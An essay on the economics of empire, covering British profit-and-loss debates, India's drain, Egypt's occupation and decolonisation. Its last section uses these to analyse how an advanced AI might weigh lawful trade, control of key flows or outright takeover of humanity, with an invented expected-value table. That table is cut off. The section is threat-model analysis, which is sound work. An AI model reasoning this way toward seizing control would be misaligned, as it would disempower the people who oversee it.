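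Davis and Huttenback examined the shareholder registers of 260 companies to find out who gained. Aristocrats, other members of the elite and London businessmen were the most likely to hold imperial shares, while the middle classes paid a disproportionate part of the taxes. In an earlier article, *The Political Economy of British Imperialism* (1982), they had already suggested that the empire redistributed income within Britain more than it transferred income from the colonies.

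The profit figures are less reliable than the sample size suggests. Of the 447 firms in the 1982 article, 205 came from a random sample of companies on the London Stock Exchange, but Davis and Huttenback included the other 242 simply because their records existed. Firms that left records may have lasted longer and done better than the rest.

Offer (1993), in *The British Empire, 1870-1914*, also criticises the way Davis and Huttenback derived returns from company accounts. A firm's profit can differ greatly from what its shareholders earn. Suppose a mining company raised £100,000 and now makes £12,000 a year. Its accounts show a profit of 12 per cent, but an investor who buys shares at twice their original price earns only 6 per cent.

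The accounts also leave out many people who could have gained. Balachandran points out that British money invested in plantations, railways and shipping made tea, sugar and other food cheaper for British workers. It also brought orders to British factories. Davis and Huttenback gave trade only three pages and treated the colonies' access to the British market there as a cost to Britain. Their evidence that the rich held most of the shares is convincing, but that alone does not prove that everybody else lost.

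### The burden of imperial defence

O'Brien (1988) reached a similar conclusion from the taxpayer's side in *The Costs and Benefits of British Imperialism 1846-1914*. He argued that heavy public spending on the empire was neither necessary nor sufficient for Britain's economic growth, and that the empire was a costly alternative to social reform at home. According to the IEA, he estimated that Britain could have cut its taxes by almost a quarter without the empire. Central government took roughly 7 or 8 per cent of national income in these years, so the saving would have been slightly less than 2 per cent of national income.

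Paul Kennedy, a historian of the great powers, replied in 1989 that Britain's defence spending was modest for such a rich country with so much to protect. He also doubted that its rivals would have left Britain alone if it had had no colonies. O'Brien answered that France and Germany had shown no sign of wanting the territories Britain held. Balachandran thinks this is irrelevant, because a Victorian minister could not have known it.

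Britain's geography also makes it hard to say which ships the empire required. An island that imported much of its food needed a strong navy with or without colonies, and navies cost more than armies. Britain relied on paid volunteers, while France and Germany relied on conscripts. Suppose a state calls up 500,000 men who could each earn £40 a year and pays them £10. Its budget shows a cost of £5 million a year, but the men lose another £15 million in wages. Comparing budgets therefore makes conscript armies look cheaper than they were.

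Offer recalculated the burden and found that Britain's defence costs compared well with those of France and Germany. He also used an economic theory of alliances to explain the colonies' low spending. If a squadron of cruisers costs £5 million and is worth £10 million to Britain but only £1 million to New Zealand, Britain will pay for it whether or not New Zealand contributes. New Zealand gets free protection, but Britain still gains £5 million, so its larger payment is not necessarily a subsidy.

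Davis and Huttenback's accounts stop in 1912, two years before the First World War, in which the empire sent more than two and a half million men to fight for Britain. Offer argued that the accounts should include this help, because colonies that had paid little for defence in peacetime provided soldiers, food and money when Britain needed them most.

O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura reply that the colonies supplied only a small fraction of what it took to defeat Germany. They add that Britain was so occupied with its empire before 1914 that it failed to build the alliances and army that might have deterred Germany, which they call the most costly strategic error in European history. They may be right, but this is hard to reconcile with O'Brien's claim about taxes, because taxpayers would have saved nothing if Britain had left its empire and spent the savings on a large army for Europe.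 The two expect only some reduction in taxes from giving up the colonies, and perhaps not a sharp one.

### How much trade depended on the colonies' tariffs

The economist Michael Edelstein estimated what Britain would have lost without control of its colonies. In the milder of his two scenarios, the colonies are as developed as they were in reality but suddenly adopt the trade policies of independent countries such as the United States, Germany and France. In the stronger one, they also developed more slowly without British rule and so traded less. The table shows Britain's gain from the empire as a share of its national income.

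| Estimate | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| 1981, milder scenario | 1.1 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| 1981, stronger scenario | 3.6 per cent | 5.4 per cent |
| 1994, range | 1.6 to 4.3 per cent | 4.9 to 6.5 per cent |

The assumed tariffs matter so much because most of the gain consists of exports that they would have kept out. Simplified, the calculation is

*loss ÷ national income = exports to the empire ÷ national income × share of exports lost × share of their value not recovered.*

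Suppose exports to the empire made up 8 per cent of Britain's national income, and independent colonies would have set tariffs that cut those exports by 40 per cent. Colonial independence would then have lost Britain 3.2 per cent of its income if the workers and machines that made the lost exports had stood idle. If the tariffs had cut exports by only 10 per cent, the loss would have been 0.8 per cent.

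Edelstein assumed that none of the value would be recovered, so O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura treat his figures as upper limits. If British firms had found other uses for three-quarters of the resources, the first loss in this example would also fall to 0.8 per cent. Spanish exporters quickly recovered from losing their protected markets in Cuba, Puerto Rico and the Philippines in 1898, and O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura see no reason why British firms would have done worse. They estimate that the net gain from imperial trade may have been as little as 2 per cent of national income.

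That is close to the tax saving that O'Brien once expected from giving up the empire, so whether Britain made a profit or a loss depends on fairly small changes in the assumptions. Cain (1998), in *Was it Worth Having?*, places Edelstein and Offer among those more willing to accept that the nation as a whole might have gained, though very unequally. He thinks the debate is too narrow and that historians should look at how the empire shaped British society and politics, as people did at the time.

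The political argument has continued. Kristian Niemietz's *Imperial Measurement* (IEA, 2024) concludes that any overall gain was very modest and that the empire may well have lost Britain money. In a reply, *Imperial Mismeasurement* (University of Sussex, 2024), the historian Alan Lester rejects most of this cost-benefit analysis but welcomes Niemietz's admission that colonialism left corrupt institutions behind.

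### Cheaper loans and more trade

Niall Ferguson and Moritz Schularick measured a different possible benefit in 2006. They compared the interest that colonies and independent countries paid on loans in London between 1880 and 1913, using a regression of roughly this form:

*interest rate above Britain's = effect of economic conditions − discount for colonies + error.*

One study found that British colonies paid about one percentage point less interest on loans than independent countries in similar economic circumstances. For poorer colonies in Africa and Asia, the difference was about 1.75 points, which would save £17,500 a year on a loan of £1 million. The study concluded that investors thought a country under British rule was less likely to default.

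Olivier Accominotti, Marc Flandreau and Riad Rezzik objected in 2011 that this method treats colonies and independent states as the same kind of borrower. Lenders judged an independent country by its debts, exports and record of repayment, but they gave less weight to a colony's own finances because they expected London to supervise it. The same economic conditions therefore could not have the same effect on both kinds of borrower.

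Suppose an independent country with sound finances pays 1 percentage point more interest than Britain, one with poor finances pays 4 points more, and colonies of both kinds pay 0.8 points more. Colonial status then saves the borrower with sound finances 0.2 points and the one with poor finances 3.2 points, so the average saving of 1.7 points describes neither. Some colonies may still have saved a lot if the objection is right, but Ferguson and Schularick's average would be a poor guide to what any particular colony gained by being British.

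This benefit also went mostly to the borrower. Davis and Huttenback counted cheap colonial loans as a cost to Britain because they thought the loans pushed up interest rates for British firms. Balachandran doubts that the effect was large. Colonies that borrowed with British guarantees had to keep their reserves in London, which helped lower interest rates there.

Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier found in 2008 that belonging to the same empire roughly doubled trade between two territories in the decades before 1914. The effect was similar in the British, French, German, Spanish and American empires. They attributed the increase to common languages, common currencies, customs unions and preferential tariffs.

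Some of this trade may have predated annexation, since imperial powers had reason to annex places where their merchants already traded. Britain's gain was also much smaller than the increase in trade. If a merchant sells £200 of cloth to a colony instead of £100, but could have sold the extra £100 in Argentina for nearly the same price, Britain is hardly any richer.

### Why India was different

India paid for far more of its own defence than most colonies did. Its contribution looks small in Davis and Huttenback's per-head comparison because Indians were so poor. Around 1900 the Indian government spent about £16 million a year on an army of more than 200,000 men, or roughly £0.07 for each of British India's 230 million people. Lord Curzon, the viceroy, estimated the average Indian's income at £2 a year. On his figure, the army took about 3.5 per cent of Indian income, while £1 a head took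 about 2.5 per cent of British income. Britain also used Indian troops in places such as China and Egypt, and often charged India for part of the cost.

The Indian government also sent money to London every year to cover what officials called the home charges, which came to about £17 million around 1900. These included interest on loans and railway investments, pensions for retired officials and soldiers, military costs and the expenses of the India Office, a government department in London.

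Indian exports provided the sterling for these payments. Suppose a London merchant in 1900 owes an exporter in Calcutta 1,500 rupees for jute. He buys a bill for that amount from the India Office for £100 and sends it to Calcutta, where the exporter's bank exchanges it at the Indian treasury for 1,500 rupees of tax revenue. As with Bengal's cloth after 1765, Indian taxpayers have paid for the export. The £100 stays in London, where the India Office can spend it on pensions.

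Dadabhai Naoroji, an Indian businessman who won a seat in the British Parliament in 1892, called this outflow a "drain". In a Gresham College lecture (2023), the historian Martin Daunton explains that Naoroji meant a loss of knowledge as well as money. British officials took their knowledge home when they retired, while educated Indians had little chance to gain the same experience. Naoroji also calculated that Indians paid twice as large a share of their income in tax as the English did.

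India's exports helped Britain pay for its imports, a benefit that the home charges do not include. India had a trade surplus with the United States and continental Europe, while Britain had a deficit with them. India spent much of its surplus in Britain or transferred it there, which gave Britain the means to cover its deficit. India received only about a tenth of Britain's overseas investment, but Balachandran argues that its surplus helped make the rest possible by letting Britain lend abroad what it earned from shipping and finance.

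Recent estimates of the drain run to trillions of pounds. In 2017 the economist Utsa Patnaik took India's export surpluses between 1765 and 1938, added interest at 5 per cent a year up to the present and arrived at about £9.2 trillion. Her better-known figure of $45 trillion is the same sum converted at the colonial-era rate of about $4.80 to the pound. Oxfam reported in 2025 that Britain had taken almost $65 trillion between 1765 and 1900.

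Interest makes up most of these totals. At 5 per cent, £1 taken in 1765 grows to about £198,000 after 250 years. At 3 per cent it grows to only £1,620, so the choice of rate changes the total more than a hundredfold. Nobody can know what India would have earned on the money, and no ordinary investment has paid 5 per cent without interruption since 1765.

Economic historians such as Tirthankar Roy also object to treating the whole export surplus as loss. Some of it paid interest on loans that had built railways and irrigation canals, so an account of the drain should include what the canals added to Indian harvests. Naoroji's argument still holds in part, because India got nothing in return for paying for a war in Africa, and Indians had no power to refuse either that expense or the loans.

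Without the added interest, the yearly amounts were much smaller. Angus Maddison, who compiled historical statistics of national income, put the drain at roughly 1 per cent of Indian income between the late 1860s and 1930. That would not explain most of India's poverty, but it was a substantial sum for a country that could invest only a few per cent of its income. Most of it went to Britain, which was much richer.

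### A colony that paid for its own rule

The French in West Africa also made colonial subjects pay for most of their own government. In a 2014 study of the public accounts of French West Africa, a federation of eight colonies, Élise Huillery found that conquering and governing it took only 0.29 per cent of France's yearly public spending. Of this, 0.24 percentage points went on the military and central administration and 0.05 on developing the colonies.

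French taxpayers supplied about 2 per cent of the colonies' public revenue, so Africans paid nearly all the rest through local taxes. A disproportionate share of this revenue went to the salaries of French officials. A district governor's salary could appear in a colonial budget as spending on Africans, although much of its value went to a Frenchman.

An older calculation makes the French Empire look far more expensive. In 1936 Grover Clark added France's civil spending in all its colonies to a share of its army and navy budgets. He based that share on how much of France's trade was with the colonies. According to O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura, he concluded that between 1894 and 1934 the empire cost French taxpayers 21 per cent of the value of its trade with France.

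Clark covered a larger territory, but he also counted forces that France might have kept anyway as a colonial cost. Huillery's method is better for finding out who paid for colonial government, but it cannot show whether France would have built a smaller navy without colonies. O'Brien and Offer disagree over the same problem.

### Rule compared with informal control

Most of these studies compare the empire with no empire, but British ministers could often control a few of a territory's decisions instead of governing it. Many of the gains and costs of rule look smaller when compared with that option.

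Edelstein's estimate depends largely on British rule having kept colonial tariffs low. Britain and the other powers held China's tariff down by treaty for more than eighty years without governing the country. If a treaty could have done the same in India, governing India brought only the extra trade that came with British courts, railways and a shared currency. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura think that a gradual withdrawal from formal rule would probably not have reduced British trade or returns on investment before 1914, though they are describing a world in which most markets stayed fairly open.

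Countries could also borrow more cheaply without being annexed. The Ottoman government borrowed at about half its earlier interest rate after its creditors took over some of its revenues, and bond prices rose across the Caribbean and Central America after Roosevelt promised to intervene. If foreign supervision of a colony's finances would also have reassured lenders, Ferguson and Schularick's discount overstates what the colony gained from British rule.

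Britain could not have saved a quarter of its taxes, O'Brien's figure, by switching to informal control. It would still have needed warships to enforce its treaties and protect its trade, and these were a large part of the defence budget. It could have saved on garrisons and administration, but colonial taxpayers already paid for much of both.

India is the strongest case that governing the empire paid. Ruling India gave Britain an army of 200,000 men and the right to tax 230 million people, which no treaty port or debt commission gave a foreign power, although the princes of the subsidiary alliances also paid for British-led troops. India was valuable to Britain mainly because its government could make Indians pay for things Britain wanted. A treaty with an independent Indian state would probably have made them pay for less.

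In a passage quoted in the IEA's rejoinder to him, Lester argues that British officials constantly weighed the costs of conquest and rule against the benefits to Britons. Their decisions are evidence of what they expected, but the results could be disappointing, and the officials paid little of the cost themselves. Balachandran adds that governments sometimes took a colony to keep a rival out, which might have seemed worthwhile even if the colony itself lost money.

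A more direct test would compare British trade, profits and military spending in Burma and Siam before and after Britain annexed Burma. It would have to allow for the reasons Britain annexed Burma but not Siam, because a country with better land or more teak could have brought in more money whether or not Britain governed it.

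## When informal control gave way to rule, and when rule was given up

A dominant power that can get what it wants from a country without governing it has little reason to take it over. But Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, after six years of trying to control only its finances, and then claimed large parts of Africa where its merchants already traded. It gave up most of its empire in about 25 years after 1945.

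A simplified comparison, with invented numbers, shows how small a change can reverse the choice. All amounts are yearly averages.

*return from informal control = (1 − q)E − M − pK*

*return from rule = R − G*

Under informal control, the imperial power extracts E and spends M on consuls, warships and friendly rulers. With probability p the arrangement breaks down and the power has to send an expedition costing K, and with probability q a rival shuts it out of the market. Under rule, the power extracts R and spends G on governing.

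If E is 10, M is 2, K is 20, p is 0.1, q is zero, R is 14 and G is 9, informal control returns 6 and rule returns 5. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Informal control | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 |
| Breakdown more likely (p = 0.2) | 4 | 5 |
| Rival may shut the market (q = 0.2) | 4 | 5 |
| Governing becomes cheaper (G = 7) | 6 | 7 |

Rule becomes the better choice once p rises above 0.15, q rises above 0.1 or G falls below 8. Smaller changes can have the same effect together. With p at 0.13 and q at 0.05, informal control returns only 4.9.

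The formula leaves out the cost of conquest. If rule returns 1 a year more than informal control but conquest costs 20, the power needs twenty years to recover the money. But after informal control breaks down, the power may already have spent the 20 on an expedition. Its army is then in the capital, and ruling looks cheaper than it did a year earlier.

### Egypt's debts and Urabi's revolt

Egypt was a largely self-governing province of the Ottoman Empire under a hereditary viceroy, the khedive. Khedive Ismail borrowed heavily in Europe, and in 1875 he sold his stake of about 44 per cent in the Suez Canal company to the British government for £4 million. Even so, in April 1876 he suspended payments on debts of roughly £90 million.

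In May 1876 Ismail, the khedive of Egypt, set up the Caisse de la Dette Publique, a commission of Europeans that received the revenues pledged to bondholders. Later that year he accepted a British controller of revenue and a French controller of expenditure, an arrangement known as the Dual Control. In 1878 he also had to appoint a British finance minister and a French minister of public works. He dismissed them the following April, and in June the Ottoman sultan, under pressure from Britain and France, deposed him in favour of his son Tewfik.

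In 1880 the Law of Liquidation committed about half of Egypt's revenue to the debt. The government had already cut the army to save money. Egyptian-born officers resented the cuts and the Turkish-speaking elite's better chances of promotion. Colonel Ahmed Urabi became their leader in 1881, and a protest that September forced Tewfik to summon a chamber of notables. Its members wanted to vote on the half of the budget that did not go to creditors, but the British and French controllers opposed even that.

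In January 1882 Britain and France sent a joint note promising to support Tewfik. The note made him look like their puppet and drove the chamber closer to the army. Urabi became war minister in February. British and French warships arrived at Alexandria in May, and in June riots there killed about 50 Europeans and probably more Egyptians. The French ships left, and on 11 July the British ships bombarded the city's forts. Britain could not persuade the sultan to send troops in time. A British army defeated Urabi at Tel el-Kebir on 13 September and reached Cairo the next day.

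Wang's *Parliament and Empire* finds that the canal, British investments and national prestige all influenced Britain's decision to invade Egypt. British investors held nearly half of Egypt's debt. The prime minister, Gladstone, owned Egyptian bonds but told Parliament that the bombardment had almost nothing to do with bondholders. *Egypt's Occupation* gives more weight to the debt, describing the invasion as a means of securing payment and stopping a movement for constitutional government. Urabi had not blocked the canal before Britain attacked, so defending the canal is a weaker explanation for the timing.

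Whichever motive mattered most, foreign control of the finances had helped to cause the revolt. The formula treats the chance of breakdown, p, as fixed, but heavier extraction can raise it. Informal control returns 4 if taking 10 a year makes p 0.2, but 5 if taking 9 keeps p at 0.1. A power that demanded less might have kept control for longer.

### An occupation meant to be brief

Gladstone had opposed taking Egypt five years earlier, warning that a first foothold there would be "the almost certain egg of a North African empire". After Tel el-Kebir, Wang notes, he hoped to begin withdrawing "in a week or two". By November, The Spectator described a garrison of 12,000 that Egypt would pay for and that would stay only as long as the country's condition required.

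Britain abolished the Dual Control that month and sent Lord Dufferin to reorganise the government. According to *Europe and Africa*, Dufferin put European advisers in every branch of the administration but left the public posts to Egyptians. This cost Britain little, but the khedive, who had disbanded the army that rebelled against him, depended on British troops to stay on his throne.

The occupation soon involved Britain in Sudan, which Egypt governed. Rebels led by a religious leader, the Mahdi, destroyed an Egyptian army there in November 1883, and Britain told Egypt to leave. The Egyptian prime minister objected, so in January 1884 the British foreign secretary declared that Egyptian ministers must follow British advice on important questions or lose office. The prime minister resigned within days. Britain sent Charles Gordon, who had fought the Taiping in China, to arrange the withdrawal.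 The Mahdi's army killed him at Khartoum in January 1885, and the British public blamed Gladstone.

Gladstone's remark that "we are an Egyptian government" was true even of small matters. In May 1885 he had to explain to the House of Commons why Egypt had closed a Cairo newspaper, the *Bosphore Egyptien*. He said the Egyptian decree was lawful, but that Britain had given it "distinct sanction" (Hansard). France had protested, which made the closure a dispute between the British and French governments.

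Britain did not gain full control of Egypt's revenue in return. In 1884 The Spectator's *The Egyptian Negotiations* explained that changing the Law of Liquidation still required a European conference, because most of the powers had approved it. In 1896 the Caisse granted Egypt £500,000 to help reconquer Sudan, but its French and Russian members objected, and a court with European judges made Egypt repay the money. France stopped obstructing British financial policy only in 1904, when Britain accepted French ambitions in Morocco.

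Britain tried to leave Egypt. In June 1884 it agreed with France not to stay beyond January 1888, in return for France giving up the Dual Control, as The Spectator reported. The conditional agreement lapsed when a conference on Egypt's finances failed. In 1887 Britain offered to withdraw within three years if it could return in an emergency, but France and Russia persuaded the sultan not to ratify the terms. Britain wanted the right to return because it expected another breakdown, and its rivals feared that this right would make British control permanent.

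Evelyn Baring, later Lord Cromer, directed Egypt's government from 1883 to 1907, though his title was only British consul-general. In 1908 he wrote that the self-government Urabi's supporters wanted had been impossible in 1882 and still was. He knew Egypt's administration well, but he was also defending his own career. In December 1914, after the Ottoman Empire had entered the First World War against it, Britain replaced the khedive and declared a formal protectorate.

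### The race for tropical Africa

In July 1884 the German envoy Gustav Nachtigal signed treaties with the rulers of Douala, on the coast of Cameroon. The British consul, Edward Hewett, arrived a few days later with treaties of his own. British merchants had traded there for decades without needing British rule, but they now faced a German government that could tax or exclude them. Within a year Britain had declared a protectorate over the nearby coast of the Niger delta.

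The General Act of the Berlin conference, signed in February 1885, then set rules for new claims on the African coast. A power taking territory there had to notify the others and maintain enough authority to protect existing rights and, where agreed, freedom of trade. The second requirement became known as effective occupation. It covered only coasts, and Britain had kept protectorates out of it, but governments soon applied the principle more widely. In 1887 Britain rejected Portugal's claim to a belt of land across southern Africa because Portugal did not occupy it.

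The principle made informal influence a weaker defence against rivals. A power that relied on friendly chiefs and a few trading posts might lose the area to one that sent officials. Each government therefore had a reason to claim land early, even if all of them would have preferred to trade without governing.

Bonfatti (2012) gives an economic model of this rivalry in *Trade and the Pattern of European Imperialism, 1492-2000*. In its simplest version, Britain, France and a potential colony each have one unit of raw materials, but only Britain and France have manufactures. The price of manufactures, measured in raw materials, is the total supply of raw materials divided by the total supply of manufactures among the countries that trade with one another. The table uses this formula to show the price Britain's manufactures would fetch in two cases.

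| Who trades with the colony | Britain and France each have 2 units of manufactures | Britain has 2, France has 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 | 1 |
| Britain only | 1 | 1 |
| France only | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When Britain and France are equals, Britain gains by excluding France from the colony. If Britain has a large enough lead, it already supplies the whole colonial market and gains nothing from annexation. It must still be ready to stop France from annexing the colony, because being shut out would halve the price of British manufactures. This pattern fits Britain's reliance on naval power in the mid-nineteenth century and the wave of annexations after 1880, when Germany, France and the United States were catching up.

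The fit is far from perfect, because Britain annexed the Punjab, Sind and much else during its years of greatest industrial advantage. Bonfatti attributes such conquests to aims other than trade, which leaves them outside the model. In Africa, Britain did not use its new colonies to exclude foreign goods before the 1930s, which is more consistent with annexing them for fear that rivals would shut out British goods than with a wish to shut out foreign ones.

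### Investments that one government could protect

Some foreign investments were easier than others to protect by taking over a country. Frieden (1994), in *International investment and colonial control*, expects colonial rule where profits are easy to seize or protect on the spot and one government can protect them without help from others. Mines and plantations are the main examples. A local government that seized a copper mine could hire engineers and sell the copper, but soldiers could guard the mine for the company.

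A foreign company's branch factory is harder for a government to exploit after seizing it. A seized Ford plant, for example, would still need parts, designs and a brand from Ford. The government could try to sell the plant back, but Ford would have reason to fear a second seizure. The company therefore has some protection against seizure even without an army.

Lenders to governments need a different kind of protection. A government that defaults can carry on if one large lender offers it new money, so creditors have to act together, and each knows that its own refusal matters. According to this theory, defaults should lead to joint bodies such as the Ottoman debt administration more often than to colonies. Frieden cites evidence that French bankers favoured international cooperation in Morocco, the Ottoman Empire and China, while French mining interests wanted a Moroccan protectorate.

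Later expropriations support the premise that mines and oil wells are easy to seize. In one study of 76 countries, extractive industries accounted for 59 per cent of expropriations by the governments that were most selective about what they took. But this does not show that Europeans founded colonies to protect such assets. Much of Africa had little European investment before annexation, and colonial governments often provided the land, labour and railways that made mines and plantations profitable, so in those places rule may have caused the investment. Legal History Blog's *Yackee on Colonialism, Foreign Investment and the Frieden Thesis* (2022) describes work by Jason Yackee that also disputes Frieden's account of colonialism as protection against expropriation, using evidence from French Africa.

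Egypt and Persia fit the theory poorly. Egypt's main foreign obligation was a debt, and the creditors had already formed a joint commission for it, yet Britain occupied the country in 1882. Persia had a valuable oilfield that troops could have guarded, but Britain never annexed the country. *Inequality, foreign investment and imperialism* (Milanovic 2017) lists Egypt and Tunisia among debtors that foreign powers controlled through threats instead of conquest. But France also occupied Tunisia, in 1881, so in both countries conquest followed control of the debt.

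The political scientist David Lake treats the choice between informal control and rule as a trade-off between the risk of opportunism and the burden of governing. A partner that keeps its freedom may, for example, demand more money or side with a rival. Tighter control reduces this risk, but the dominant power then has to supervise, pay or coerce people who would otherwise look after themselves. It should therefore accept more of that burden when it has no substitute for what the partner provides.

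A navy that can refuel at any of five harbours can ignore an unreasonable demand from one of them, but Britain had no alternative to the Suez Canal. This helps explain why it valued Egypt so highly, though not why it invaded before anyone had closed the canal. The cost of governing is also hard to predict because it depends heavily on how strongly people resist.

### When settlers wanted the land

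Settlers who wanted to farm needed land that other people already owned or used. A merchant could find customers through a treaty port without any change in who owned the countryside, but a European farmer in Kenya needed a title to land, a court that would uphold it and police to keep the previous occupants away. In the formula, E is close to zero because informal control cannot supply what the settlers want.

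Settlement also raised the cost of rule. Britain took sovereignty over New Zealand in 1840, when few Europeans lived there. In the 1860s, disputes over land led to wars with Māori in which Britain deployed more than 10,000 troops. Britain then withdrew them and left the settlers' government to pay for its own defence. The dispossession of Māori continued at less cost to British taxpayers.

European settlement did not always require European rule. Argentina's army conquered the Indigenous peoples of the southern plains, mainly between 1878 and 1885, and the Argentine government distributed the land. British investors and immigrants benefited from the conquest without Britain having to carry it out or govern the territory.

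### Giving up rule after 1945

A revolt in Iraq made Britain change how it controlled the country. Britain had captured Iraq from the Ottomans and was governing it directly when a rising in 1920 cost about £40 million to suppress. The following year Britain installed a king, Faisal, and began to work through his government. It recognised Iraq's independence in 1932 but kept air bases there, and a largely foreign-owned company kept the main oil concession. When hostile officers took power in 1941, Britain restored a friendly government by invading, the kind of expedition that pK stands for.

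After 1945 nationalism raised the cost of governing in many colonies at once. In India, Britain faced mass politics, a naval mutiny in 1946 and a shortage of British officials. India had also become less useful to the British Treasury. Britain had agreed to pay for much of the Indian army's work abroad during the war, and by the end of the war it owed India more than £1 billion. In the formula, R had fallen while G had risen. India became independent in 1947.

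Suppose that before nationalism spreads, R is 14 and G is 7, so rule returns 7, while informal control returns 6. If G then rises to 12, rule returns only 2, and the power should leave if it can still trade and invest under a friendly independent government. But if nationalists also cut E from 10 to 5, informal control returns only 1, and the power has little to gain from either method.

In 1957 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked officials for something like a profit and loss account for each colony. They found the economic arguments for and against leaving fairly evenly balanced. Malaya and Ghana became independent that year. British companies kept most of their rubber estates and tin mines in Malaya. In 1953 Gallagher and Robinson had predicted that British West Africa, which included Ghana, would follow India from formal to informal ties.

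France kept tighter control over several former African colonies. These countries used a currency guaranteed by France and held much of their foreign reserves at the French Treasury. When Guinea voted for immediate independence in 1958, France abruptly withdrew its officials and aid. Guinea's government survived, but other governments could see how France might punish disobedience. In 1964 French troops restored Gabon's president after a coup.

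Foreign control did not always survive independence. In July 1956, weeks after the last British troops had left Egypt, President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company. Britain and France invaded alongside Israel, but the United States refused to support the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. In the early 1970s, oil-producing governments took over most foreign oil investments in developing countries. Decolonisation changed only the form of control where former rulers could still direct important decisions, but in these cases they had lost much of that ability too.

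Grossman and Iyigun model why profitable colonies could become unprofitable. In their model, local people can put effort into either production or taking back part of the colonists' income. The more effort they put into taking back income, the less valuable the colony becomes to investors. This offers one explanation for withdrawal even where the land and minerals were as valuable as before.

Another explanation is that colonial trade mattered less to the imperial powers. In a second version of Bonfatti's model, British and French manufactures are different products instead of perfect substitutes. If Britain shuts French goods out of its empire, British consumers lose access to those products too. If the products are varied enough, this loss outweighs the gain from exclusion. Industrial countries can then do better by trading with one another than by competing for colonies.

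The timing fits Africa in the 1960s better than India in 1947. According to the same study, markets outside the industrial world took roughly half of British exports until after the Second World War. Bonfatti also accepts Algeria and the Portuguese colonies as exceptions to the idea that empires ended because they were no longer profitable. France fought in Algeria, home to about a million Europeans, until 1962, and Portugal held its African colonies until soldiers overthrew its dictatorship in 1974.

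### Prestige, strategy and misjudgement

Some conquests are hard to justify with any reasonable estimate of profit. Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935 partly to avenge a defeat there in 1896, then spent heavily on garrisons and roads and received little trade in return. Adding the value of prestige to R cannot explain the decision to invade if that value is inferred from the decision itself.

Ministers could also gain politically from a campaign when their country did not benefit. Wang finds that the Egyptian campaign made Gladstone more popular than anything else in his career, and the House of Commons approved money for it by 277 votes to 21. That popularity gave ministers a reason to act that would not appear in an account of the nation's gains and losses.

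Occupying one territory can create strategic reasons to hold others. After occupying Egypt, British officials worried that a rival on the upper Nile could threaten Egypt's water supply, which became a reason to keep Uganda and reconquer Sudan. Historians disagree about how much Egypt influenced the division of the rest of Africa. But ruling Egypt clearly cost more than its garrison, because protecting it gave Britain new territory to defend.

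Governments also misjudged how likely informal control was to break down. British and French ministers treated Urabi's movement mainly as an army mutiny and underestimated its civilian support. His supporters had said publicly that Egypt would honour its debts, so accepting the chamber's demand for a say over half the budget might have preserved both the payments and informal control. Britain and France never tested the promise to pay, and it might not have lasted.

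## Would an advanced AI prefer control of flows to direct rule?

Writers on AI risk ask what an AI system would do if it became capable enough to overpower humanity. It could conquer and govern people, trade with them, or take what it wanted while human governments stayed in office. No AI system has yet had that choice, so these writers argue from incentives and from analogies, some of them to empires.

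Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes three things that could happen to people. Domination is AI systems holding illegitimate power over what people do, incapacitation is people losing the ability to build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement is humanity losing its influence over the direction of civilisation. These terms also help to sort forms of empire, though that is not Bales's purpose. An AI that governed people directly would dominate them, while one that controlled only chips, energy or payments might leave most daily lives alone and still disenfranchise humanity.

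### Conquest through allies and seized ports

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compares AI takeover to imperial conquest in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), which argues that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes defeat much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, took the Aztec emperor hostage and for a time ruled the capital through him. By the final assault in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 soldiers and later ruled through another, Manco Inca, who escaped and led a revolt. Afonso de Albuquerque, who commanded the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean, seized ports instead of empires.

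Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them. By the end, the advisers are the real rulers, and the people who obey them put down rebellions by those who do not. This would be a kind of indirect rule. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", and says an AI takeover would probably be mostly non-military.

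Kokotajlo asks whether an AI with few resources could take over, not which form of control it would choose. His cases give mixed evidence about which form it would prefer. Spain soon replaced its captive emperors with a colonial government, while Portugal mostly kept to its ports. But Portugal was too weak to conquer the large states around the Indian Ocean, so its restraint is little evidence of what a much stronger power would prefer. Kokotajlo also overstates Portugal's success in writing that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, since Portugal did not secure Hormuz until 1515 and never took Aden.

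In discussion of the talk, one commenter argued that ruling territory must usually be profitable, because otherwise large empires would never have formed. The accounts of the British Empire give reason to doubt this. An empire that loses the country money can still grow if investors, settlers or ministers gain from it and other people pay.

James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (January 2026), an essay written with extensive AI assistance, also compares AI with empires. It cites Portugal's trading posts and the East India Company, which began with commercial aims and ended up governing. Miller warns that an advanced AI "need not hold formal sovereignty to become effectively unstoppable". He chose his examples because they had caused serious harm, so they can show that such harm happens but not how often.

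The Company's history may not apply to AI. The Company took over Bengal's revenue because it expected the land tax to bring in far more than its trade did. An AI would have the same motive to govern only if people produced something it wanted and could tax.

### When takeover beats the alternatives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats takeover as a choice that an AI would compare with its other options. The AI would first need to be able to make and carry out long plans, and to have goals that reach far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. Leaving out any aversion it might have to lying or killing along the way, it would then attempt a takeover if

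*chance of success × value of success + chance of failure × value of failure > value of the best peaceful option.*

If an AI would almost certainly succeed in taking over the world, even a slight preference for ruling it is enough reason to try. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that success is almost certain. If success is less certain, the AI's choice depends much more on what it could get peacefully and on how bad failure would be for it.

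Control of flows adds a middle option to Carlsmith's comparison. In the table, an AI can trade within the law, gain control of a few essential flows, or try to take over and rule. The values are invented and measure how fully the AI achieves its goals, after accounting for the burden of governing.

| Option | Value if it succeeds | Value if it fails | Weaker AI: chance of success | Weaker AI: average value | Stronger AI: chance of success | Stronger AI: average value |
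|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful trade | 50 | – | 100% | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Control of flows | 80 | 10 | 80% | 66 | 95% | 76.5 |
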